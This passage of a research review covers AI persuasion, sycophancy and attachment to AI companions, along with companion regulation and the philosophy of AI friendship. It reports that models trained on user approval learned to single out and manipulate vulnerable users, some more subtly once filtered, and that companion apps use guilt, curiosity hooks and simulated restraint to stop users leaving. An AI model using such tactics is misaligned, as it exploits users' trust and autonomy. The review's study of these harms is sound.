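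Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other people and sowing doubt about the participant's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations. The model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped. The study also left out companionship and romance, where the user is likely to be fond of the AI that sends a guilt-inducing message.

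The closest thing to a test of whether AI can change what people want comes from a study of advertising in chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 keen readers chose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

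| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search engine ranked them higher** | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| **Chatbot showed them first** | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| **Chatbot tried to persuade** | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| **Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
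| **Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it** | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Labels raised the score but didn't significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book. This fits the earlier objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence, which was that disclosure alone may not protect anyone. A well-timed warning may do more. *Whale You Go Green?* cites research in which a just-in-time warning made people less likely to comply.

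Before the researchers revealed the sponsorship, each participant could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Most people in every group took the dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups, so persuaded participants were no keener on their books than people who had used a search engine. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as evidence that the chatbot had sparked genuine interest, since people who had merely gone along with it should have been quick to take the money. But Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. The chatbot may therefore have influenced only the choice, and making that choice may have led participants to value the book more.

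The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. This is a small version of the test in which people learn how a feeling came about and then decide whether they still endorse it. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. Most still wanted it. On Christman's later view, their preference is their own, provided nothing distorted their reflection, while a strict origin theorist would have to call it inauthentic. However, the book was worth only about a dollar, so few people had much reason to reconsider.

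### Training on approval

In all these trials, somebody told the AI to persuade. But a model trained on people's ratings can learn to flatter users without being told to, because a flattering reply may score as well as a helpful one.

A model can also learn to treat users differently based on what they write. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in an early and influential paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. Some of these users would reward harmful encouragement, such as support for going back to a drug, and the models learned to give it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

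The models learned to look for vulnerable people without being instructed to, because telling them apart from others earned more approval than treating everyone alike. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some cases but in others led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens in commercial products, because the users were simulated and the researchers had decided in advance what would please them. It also shows why a model could pass a test on ordinary people. If 2% of the participants in Google DeepMind's trials had been susceptible, that would have been about 200 people, and a third of them would have been reading cards rather than using the model. Even a strong effect on the rest would barely have changed the averages.

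Flattery is much easier to find in real systems. According to Ifländer and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who talked to a sycophantic system became surer that they were right and less willing to resolve their conflicts with others.

This is the best evidence so far that something like the case of the woman and her sister could happen. A chatbot that takes her side would probably make her more certain and less inclined to phone. But the finding covers only a short period, and it concerns how people judge a quarrel and what they are willing to do about it. It doesn't show that irritation hardens into contempt, or that anyone lost touch with a sister. Ifländer and colleagues also cite an analysis of chats with users who had come to harm, in which more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The researchers chose those chats because things had gone badly,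 so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

In the Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated method to examine 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that users might be losing control of their own judgment. They distinguished three ways this could happen: a conversation might distort someone's picture of reality, lead them to make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, a woman unsure about her boyfriend might ask Claude whether he is manipulative. Claude could confirm it on thin evidence, tell her that she should put protecting herself first, or write an angry message that she sends unchanged.

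| Risk | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|
| **Distorted picture of reality** | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| **Inauthentic value judgments** | About 1 in 2,100 |
| **Actions against the user's own values** | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, and the rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Severe cases were rare, but a hundred million conversations at the second rate would include nearly 48,000 of them. These figures measure the *potential* for harm. Automated analysis can detect that Claude told someone what to value, but it usually can't establish whether the person accepted that view or already held it.

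Users rated the risky conversations higher than others. Ratings fell below the usual level when people appeared to have actually acted on Claude's judgment instead of their own, and some of these people expressed regret. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations highly.

The first result is what one would expect if people rate flattery highly, and a developer who trained on such ratings without correction would encourage the conversations that worried the researchers. The later ratings bear on endorsement. A woman who sends her boyfriend an angry message soon sees his reaction, which gives her a reason independent of the chatbot to reconsider. Someone who comes to believe that his colleagues are plotting against him may never see anything he recognises as evidence against this, so his continued approval is weaker evidence that the belief serves him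 well.

### Lasting changes in what people want

None of these studies followed a person's desires over months of ordinary use. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four kinds of preference. The book experiment dealt with momentary wants, and the savings task dealt with practical goals. The political trials dealt with values, but only through one policy at a time. None of the studies tested whether a system had changed commitments that form part of a person's identity, such as Ana's view of herself as someone who loves cinema.

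AI might still have lasting effects on desires, even though persuasion faded in those trials. Participants mostly had one or a few short conversations, whereas someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening never has a ten-month break in which the effect could wear off. But nobody has shown that repeated effects add up. They might level off after a week, or the user might get bored.

A study of lasting change would have to record what people wanted before they used a system, randomly assign some of them to use it for months and the rest to a control group, and then take the system away. If the people who had used it still chose differently from the control group several months later, unprompted, the system would have changed what they wanted. The control group is needed because people's wants change anyway as they grow older, move house or have children.

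Even this wouldn't be simple. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them, and give different answers when they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A monthly questionnaire about slow films might revive a woman's interest in them. Watching what people do avoids the effects of questioning, but the petition trials show how easily an old want can look new once someone acts on it.

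Researchers also can't ethically try to make people despise their sisters, so they use novels, imaginary savings and small donations instead. Companies could learn more from the records they already hold, but Facebook's experiment was criticized because the company studied its users' emotions without asking them. The most practical subjects may be people who already choose to talk to an AI companion every day, because researchers wouldn't need to persuade them to keep coming back.

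## How AI companions produce attachment

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, uses attachment theory to explain habits such as talking to the same chatbot every evening for two years. Psychologists first developed the theory to describe the bond between infants and their caregivers. It holds that stress or discomfort makes people seek out whoever they rely on for safety. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four of the usual markers of attachment.

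| Marker | Meaning | Evidence about AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| **Proximity maintenance** | Wanting to stay close to the attachment figure | In interviews, 14 users of the companion app Replika described talking to it every day. Some kept it open while they worked. |
| **Separation distress** | Grief or longing when the figure is gone | Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet. |
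| **Safe haven** | Turning to the figure for comfort | Talking to a companion relieves loneliness for a while. |
| **Secure base** | Feeling safe enough to pursue things elsewhere | College students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students who didn't. |

De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for the last marker is the most tentative. The strength of the bond also varies between products. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. This may be partly because people who choose Replika already want a close companion.

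### How the bond forms

Many people who use AI for company don't set out to find a companion. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). In a survey of 467 people who use AI socially, practical usefulness and companionship tended to go together (Sahandi and Banks, 2026, *Self-Expansion Through AI*). Someone might open a chatbot for help with a job application and stay to talk about how nervous they are.

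Users can easily return to a chatbot because it is always available. A friend who would understand why a job interview upset them may be asleep, and a dog may be nearby but can't say that it understands. De Freitas thinks companions provoke unusually strong attachment because they combine constant availability with apparent empathy, validation and a lack of judgment. This is plausible, but it is based on comparisons with pets, celebrities and people rather than experiments that remove one feature at a time.

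A chatbot's replies also affect attachment. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which people felt close to a chatbot largely because they felt it understood and validated them. A chatbot can create this impression by mirroring users, or restating their feelings sympathetically and matching how much they reveal. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) found that ChatGPT and its users showed about the same level of self-disclosure in text conversations.

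People who feel understood tend to reveal more, and Kirk and colleagues have experimental evidence that this habit grows. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI about either personal matters or British policy debates for five to ten minutes every weekday. The people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than the policy group did, by 7.2 points on a 100-point scale after one week and 10.1 points after four. They also felt more comfortable sharing personal information, by 4.2 points after one week and 9.3 after four. Because the researchers assigned the topics, these differences can't be explained simply by some people being more inclined to confide in a chatbot.

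Kirk and colleagues gave some of the models access to earlier conversations, so they could remember details the way Tomas's chatbot remembers his brother's name, but this made little difference to attachment. Participants noticed the memory, and it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, but it didn't make them like the AI more. Warm models also seemed more personalised even when they remembered nothing.

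Memory may matter more once a bond exists. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 Chinese users who were emotionally involved with an AI, 35 of whom described it as a romantic partner. Thirty-three reported distress when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory. These users had a shared history to lose, whereas Kirk's participants had at most a month of short conversations.

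### Appearing to need the user

Attachment theory also describes a *caregiving* system, which moves people to comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. De Freitas argues that AI companions engage this system too, because they can express needs and moods of their own. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and feels he is abandoning someone. A few of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed said they comforted their AI or felt guilty for neglecting it.

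Companies can encourage this attachment. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots programmed to appear to depend on the user's daily visits, and others that unlock new capacities for people who talk to them more often. Celebrities and favourite objects don't usually make such demands. Pets do, but no company profits each time a pet wants attention.

### Replies to a goodbye

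A good time to look for such appeals is when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations, so a company can often tell that a user is about to leave.

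De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular companion apps. They had the language model GPT-4o play a human user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified them. Because the user was simulated, this part of the research shows how the apps respond but not how customers react.

The rates of manipulative replies were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, averaging 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, which shows that manipulative replies are not inevitable in companion apps.

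To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know beforehand that they would earn a little extra for staying.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
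|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| **Hints that the chatbot has something more to tell** | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| **Describes physically holding the user back** | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| **Presses the user to answer a question** | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| **Suggests the user is leaving too soon** | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| **Suggests that leaving would hurt the chatbot** | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
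| **Ignores the goodbye** | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Every tactic the researchers tested kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply, but enjoyment didn't explain any of the increase. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, often to object. Many people were just being polite. Among 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about 43% included a courteous response, and three quarters included another statement that the person was leaving. After Jessie "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant suggested talking again after eight o'clock.

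A second experiment with 1,160 people confirmed that the hint made them more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. These extra minutes are not a sign that customers are satisfied, although companies often treat time spent that way.

In a further study, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how they would react. Their intention to stop using the app was 74 on a 100-point scale after the reply about physical restraint, 70 after the one about hurting the chatbot, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the hint. The hint was the most effective tactic and also one of the safest commercially, because people weren't inclined to punish the company for it even though they recognised it as manipulative.

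None of this shows how the tactics got into the apps. On some apps, users create the characters, and some may have wanted a possessive lover. If the companies had tested many replies and kept the ones that held people longest, we might expect hints to be the most common tactic, but they came fourth. That makes deliberate selection somewhat less likely, though long-standing users may respond differently from people who have just met Jessie.

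The results are also weaker evidence for De Freitas's later account of caregiving than De Freitas suggests. De Freitas cites them as direct evidence that simulated distress triggers people's urge to care for the chatbot, but guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed, and the plea not to hurt the chatbot kept people for the shortest time of the five. This may be because people don't feel responsible for a chatbot after 15 minutes. De Freitas predicts that such pleas will work better on people who are already attached. If so, an experiment on people new to the chatbot will underestimate the effect on Leonard, the widower whose chatbot told him it would be alone all night.

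### Four weeks with a chatbot

In a longer study, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants used text or one of two voices, and were assigned personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, they ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change.

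People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and saw less of other people. This is the trial's most alarming result but also one of its weakest, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose marriage is failing, for example, may talk longer and become lonelier without either causing the other.

The comparisons between assigned groups are better evidence, and they don't show dependence consistently rising with intimacy. People assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. People who used a voice mode were less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time. But the voice modes also led people to talk for longer, so comparing equal amounts of time leaves out part of their effect.

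Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth more precisely. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and the researchers identified a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They added or subtracted this direction, called a steering vector, in measured amounts while the model wrote. At the warm end, the model joked, professed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, while at the cold end it was formal and impersonal. In their main trial, the 2,028 people they had surveyed each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

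At first, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Over the same month, people became sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with warmer versions. By the end, those who had talked to a warm version also scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

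So wanting rose while liking fell, if sadness at parting is a good measure of wanting. The measure is imperfect because most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and a person can be sad that something is ending without having craved it every day. Participants' stronger intention to seek companionship in future is more direct evidence of wanting, though people don't always do what they intend.

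Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that about 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, and 45% came to want and like it more. Because ratings fluctuate, some people would fall into the first group by chance, so comparing warm and cold versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into that group. When people also discussed personal matters, it was about one more for every 11.

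The pattern matters because people normally take a desire as some evidence that its object is enjoyable or worthwhile. In severe addictions, the drive to repeat an experience can persist after the pleasure has faded. Excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens, but the couple usually come to know each other better, whereas Kirk's participants felt that the AI understood them less as the month went on. If Tomas's evenings have followed the same pattern, his returning every night is weak evidence that he still gets much from them. He could even come to resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but only if he wished he didn't want to go back. Kirk and colleagues don't report whether their participants felt that way.

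Unlike the persuasion experiments, the trial also provides evidence that weeks of using one kind of AI can change what people want next. The researchers measured this change at the end of the month, so they don't know how long it lasted. The effect was strongest with moderate warmth, because the warmest version put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to the level of warmth with the strongest effect. Developers who train models on ratings of single conversations would tend to push them towards that level, since people give those ratings when a warm model is most appealing.

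### Relief from loneliness

Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions improved people's mood during conversations, though this effect shrank as the weeks passed. After a month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

Other experiments found short-term benefits. De Freitas describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. It helped mainly because people felt heard. They got the same relief each day for a week, but it didn't accumulate. In another experiment, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

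For some people, temporary relief may be very valuable. In one survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. These users are judging for themselves what would have happened without the app, but if even a few are right, it would be a mistake to judge companions only by their average effect on loneliness.

Whether companions help over longer periods is less clear. Sahandi and Banks found that users with closer bonds to their companions felt much more cared for, but the closeness of the bond was only weakly related to loneliness. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford University in which the people who confided most in their companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. Unhappy people have more to confide, so confiding may not be the cause of their low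 wellbeing. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites an analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. People who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely may therefore become lonelier by using it.

### When the companion changes

In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adults in other countries lost the feature too, and some took it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users found the new model colder and less flattering. OpenAI had announced this change in advance.

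De Freitas and other researchers compared 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums on Reddit in the 30 days before and after each change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% among Replika users and from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

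People who post on these forums are probably more devoted than most users, and angry customers post more than contented ones. The researchers also measured words rather than clinical symptoms. But the posts were more than complaints about a worse product. The researchers also asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app or car as at losing their companion, but they expected to mourn the companion more.

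The reactions also fit Wonderly's account of attachment. ChatGPT users still had a chatbot with the same name that was more capable in many respects, but some wanted the old one back, much as the toddler Blake refused a replacement blanket. Unlike Blake's mother, who could keep his blanket safe, users can't stop a company from changing their chatbot. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient and isn't a problem in itself, but that it leaves them vulnerable to whatever the company does next.

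### Attachment, addiction or neither

Other psychologists doubt that the word "attachment" is justified. In a critical review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people form personally meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). Vrticka (2026), in *Jusqu'où vont réellement les relations entre IA et intelligence artificielle ?*, also considers the evidence too weak to equate these bonds with those between people.

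Impram and colleagues use the same four markers as De Freitas, so they disagree mainly about how much evidence is enough. De Freitas takes the evidence for each marker from a different group: interviews with 14 Replika users for proximity, Reddit posts for distress, experiments for comfort, and college students for the secure base. This shows that some people have each marker, but not that any one person has all four. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same users and test whether they miss the companion and whether it helps them cope and take on new things.

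The review also has limits. Its authors lost the records of their original search and had to reconstruct it, they stopped at 2025, and they describe the 12 studies as a non-exhaustive set. They conclude that the case is unproven, so De Freitas could still be right. Tomas can be attached in Wonderly's sense either way, because it doesn't require him to explore the world with more confidence.

The case for addiction is weaker. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance isn't by itself addiction. In *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more*, Cohen describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were addicted to chatbots or feared becoming so. One kept deleting the app and downloading it again. Such people clearly exist, but the study can't show how common addiction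 is because it sampled only people already worried about it. The scoping review points out that some questionnaires may not distinguish emotional dependence from relying on a chatbot to get work done, so they may not settle the question either.

### Rules on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar notice when a reasonable person might be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking.

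As enacted, neither law banned companies from cultivating dependence. An early version of the California bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines also use, but legislators removed that clause. The notices have the same weakness as the EU's disclosure rule, since Sahandi and Banks found that people could feel very close to an AI without believing it had a mind.

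In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader rules that would prohibit providers from designing services to replace human relationships or induce dependence, and would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would also have to stop promptly when a user asked to leave. That last rule would cover manipulative farewells, and a regulator could enforce it without proving that anyone was attached, addicted or harmed. De Freitas similarly recommends that auditors check whether each feature supports users or makes it harder for them to leave. The exit rule would let Leonard get to bed on time, but it wouldn't affect a bond like Tomas's if it grew from two years of conversations he was always free to end.

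## Whether attachment to an AI can be genuine

Someone who doubts that a man really loves his chatbot might mean that he doesn't feel what he says he feels, or that he does but a chatbot doesn't merit the feeling. The doubter might also mean that, whatever the man feels, he and the chatbot don't have a friendship or a love affair, because those require something from both sides. Philosophers who write about AI companions rarely deny that users feel something. They disagree about whether the feelings are misplaced and whether the relationships are real friendships.

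### What users say about their feelings

For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI systems, whom they found mainly through rednote, a Chinese social media platform. Ten also had a human partner. Twelve called the relationship with the AI virtual, four called it real, and six called it both. The other eight said it had started virtual and become real.

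Participants usually knew that they weren't talking to a person. One woman said her partner was "just a server sitting somewhere", but that "the butterflies in my stomach are entirely real". A man doubted that his AI's empathy was genuine but still felt respected. Another woman had modelled her chatbot on a man who had rejected her, and had written in its instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked whether she could be his girlfriend, the chatbot said no, and it felt like being rejected again.

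Users disagreed about whether their feelings for an AI made the relationship real. One man insisted that his AI was still only ones and zeros. A woman who had exchanged more than five million words with hers thought that they had built a world out of language, and that he existed in it. Another woman compared hers to a bar host whom customers pay for company.

Participants had to have posted or commented about an AI partner at least ten times, so the study left out anyone who keeps such a relationship private. The interviewers belonged to the same community, which probably made participants more candid but, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge, could also have made the analysis too favourable. Still, the interviews are good evidence that people can feel these things without mistaking a program for a person. They can't show that the feelings are appropriate, because someone can describe a feeling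 accurately and be wrong about what merits it.

### Whether an AI can be a friend

Most philosophers who say an AI can't be a friend point to something the AI lacks. *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, explains that this may be consciousness, personhood or intention, depending on the account of friendship. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, agree that a chatbot can't care about you, but they mainly argue that you can't be friends with an AI because you can't sensibly be a friend *to* one.

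Friends care about each other's good for its own sake. Lott and Hasselberger imagine a vet who treats animals well only for the money, and who would harm them if that paid better. If you learned that a friend regarded you this way, you would stop thinking of her as a friend. But you can only care about something's good for its own sake if it has a good of its own. Fresh oil is good for a car, but what counts as good condition in a car depends on what people want cars for. A camel would need water even if nobody had ever ridden one, so its good doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Lott and Hasselberger think chatbots, like cars, have no good of their own.

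One objection is that users love the character, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger illustrate the difference with Lamentbot, an imaginary chatbot that plays someone in despair so that therapists can practise. When the software works, the character is miserable, and a virus that cheered the character up would be a fault in the software. They reply to the objection that the character is also a tool, because its makers designed it to serve people's needs.

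Lott and Hasselberger's own view of dogs weakens this reply. They accept that people can breed gentler dogs for company and still be friends with them, so something can exist partly for our purposes and have a good of its own. Their better answer, in a footnote, is that a fictional character's good is itself fictional. Despair is bad for the fictional man Lamentbot plays, but nobody is in despair when the therapist closes the program.

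Lott and Hasselberger also cast some doubt on the feeling itself. If a man says he is terrified of a water bottle but can't name anything dangerous about it, they think we may start to doubt that he is really afraid. Similarly, they would say that if Tomas understands what a chatbot is, he can't really care about it for its own sake, however he feels. This goes too far, because many people are afraid of small dogs they know are harmless, and we still call that fear. Their argument shows that Tomas's care would be misplaced, not that he doesn't have it.

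Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, also denies that people can be friends with chatbots, though she accepts that some users are passionately attached to one and want to benefit it. In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), she argues that attempting such a friendship is bad in itself, even for people who know the care isn't mutual but still experience it as mutual. The attempt is bound to fail, she says, and this frustrates the capacity for friendship, one of the most valuable human capacities, much as a stranger who blocks your way on the pavement frustrates your freedom to move. She allows that relief from loneliness may outweigh the harm.

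A commenter replied that there is nothing wrong with tying your own legs together if you want to. Someone who knowingly treats a chatbot like a friend in order to feel less lonely may be getting what she wanted. This seems right, but it wouldn't help a user who really hopes that the chatbot will become a friend.

Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, argue that some people are already friends with chatbots. They think two parties are friends if each wishes the other well and their interactions are mostly rewarding for both, even if neither feels anything. In their example, Shelly and Sam both want the best for Charlie, whose relative has just died. Shelly is so distraught that she needs looking after herself, while Sam, who is less emotional, turns up and helps. They add that people with depersonalisation disorder often can't feel love, though they know they value their families,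 and that it would be harsh to say these people can't be anyone's friend.

These examples make a good case that friends needn't feel very much. However, people with depersonalisation disorder have lives that can go well or badly, so they pass Lott and Hasselberger's test, which a chatbot still fails. Weijers and Munn reply to this sort of worry by noting that people value rivers and restored cars for their own sake. They also report that some members of a Facebook group for Replika users regularly check how their chatbot is feeling and try to support it. This shows that people have such attitudes, but it doesn't show that the attitudes make sense.

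The chatbot must also wish the user well. Weijers and Munn think Replika does, in the sense that its makers programmed it to benefit its users. They don't think being programmed rules this out, since genes and upbringing similarly determine whom humans come to care about. But by their own standard, a con artist who is good company for months isn't a friend, because he cares too little about his victim's welfare. When De Freitas and colleagues tested Replika, it sometimes responded to goodbyes manipulatively. A system trained to keep people online would be more like the con artist than like Sam.

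Weijers and Munn also infer that the conversations are rewarding, since thousands of people keep coming back to them. This was a reasonable guess in 2022, but Kirk and colleagues have since found that people can come to want an AI more while liking it less.

### Whether affection for an AI is misplaced

Tomas's feelings might be fitting responses to his chatbot even if it can't be his friend. Pruss (2026) argues in *AI and emotion* that some of them aren't, because gratitude, the sense that someone wishes you well and the sense of not being alone are fitting only as responses to a person. Pruss compares producing these feelings with a chatbot to taking a pill that gives you the warm glow of having done a good deed when you haven't done one. Pruss thinks the glow is too morally important to fake, so taking the pill would be wrong even if you knew you hadn't done a good deed.

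Pruss concludes that companies shouldn't tune chatbots to make users feel cared about, and turned down paid work reviewing Anthropic's models because of such concerns. Using a chatbot can still be acceptable. Someone who wants help with her tax return may feel grateful for a good answer, but she didn't intend to, and the help may be worth it. A company might similarly say it was only trying to make its chatbot useful, but Pruss finds this implausible because leaked chatbot instructions include guidance on emotional tone.

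Pruss's rule may forbid too much. A father who gives his daughter a teddy bear to keep her company at night deliberately makes her feel less alone, and he does nothing wrong. Pruss could answer that she is pretending. On Pruss's account, a theatre audience disapproves of the villain only hypothetically, which feels different from disapproving of a real wrongdoer. The girl's sense of company may be hypothetical in the same way. This answer is harder to apply to Tomas, who tells his chatbot about real job interviews.

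In *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?*, Weber-Guskar (2021) defends affection for machines against the charges that it involves self-deception, is not mutual and leads people to neglect others. She considers healthy adults who have other people in their lives, such as Karen, who keeps a robot dinosaur called Pleo because her flat is too small for a pet. When a visiting child breaks it, Karen doesn't want a new one.

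Weber-Guskar doesn't think a good relationship has to be mutual. Parents love newborn babies who can't love them in the same way, and people are fond of parakeets. Critics can answer that babies and parakeets at least feel something. But for Weber-Guskar, affection only means valuing a particular thing for more than its usefulness, and Karen can value Pleo this way without believing that it feels anything. Karen's happiness is fitting if it is about Pleo wagging its tail in response to her, but not if it is about Pleo being happy.

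Weber-Guskar disagrees with Lott and Hasselberger less than one might expect. Lott and Hasselberger accept that someone can cherish a lamp because his grandfather made it. Weber-Guskar doesn't claim that Pleo has any wellbeing for Karen to promote, and she leaves love and serious friendship out of her defence. She also says a machine can't offer some of the things we value most in other people, such as sharing an emotion both have felt, or staying when they could leave. Her argument shows that affection can be reasonable without these things, which supports Karen's affection for Pleo but doesn't show that Tomas has found love.

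Weber-Guskar's answers to the charge of neglect are less convincing. Critics worry that Karen might save Pleo from an oncoming car and leave a child in the road. Weber-Guskar replies that Karen would still have a duty to save the child, although her motives might change, but this doesn't address the critics' worry about what Karen would do. Weber-Guskar also denies that people wrong anyone by spending affection on machines, because nobody has a right to be loved. If children do have this right, as Liao argues, her reply fails for a father who spends every evening with a chatbot instead of his daughter, though it may hold for Tomas, who lives alone.

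Weber-Guskar suggests that users who seem to be deceiving themselves may only be imagining that the machine has feelings, as people do with characters in novels. Kaczmarek, in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked*, also thinks that honest AI companions are deceptive only in a weak sense. A chatbot that poses as a human on a dating app plainly deceives people, and so does a chatbot girlfriend that fakes emotion to sell a man a premium subscription, even if he knows it is a bot.

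### Attachment as make-believe

Several philosophers have developed the comparison with novels into a view called chatbot fictionalism. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a game of make-believe, much as a cardboard box can be a ship in a children's game. Applied to emotions, the view is that Tomas responds to his chatbot much as a reader responds to Anna Karenina. The reader cries when Anna dies, though he knows she never lived.

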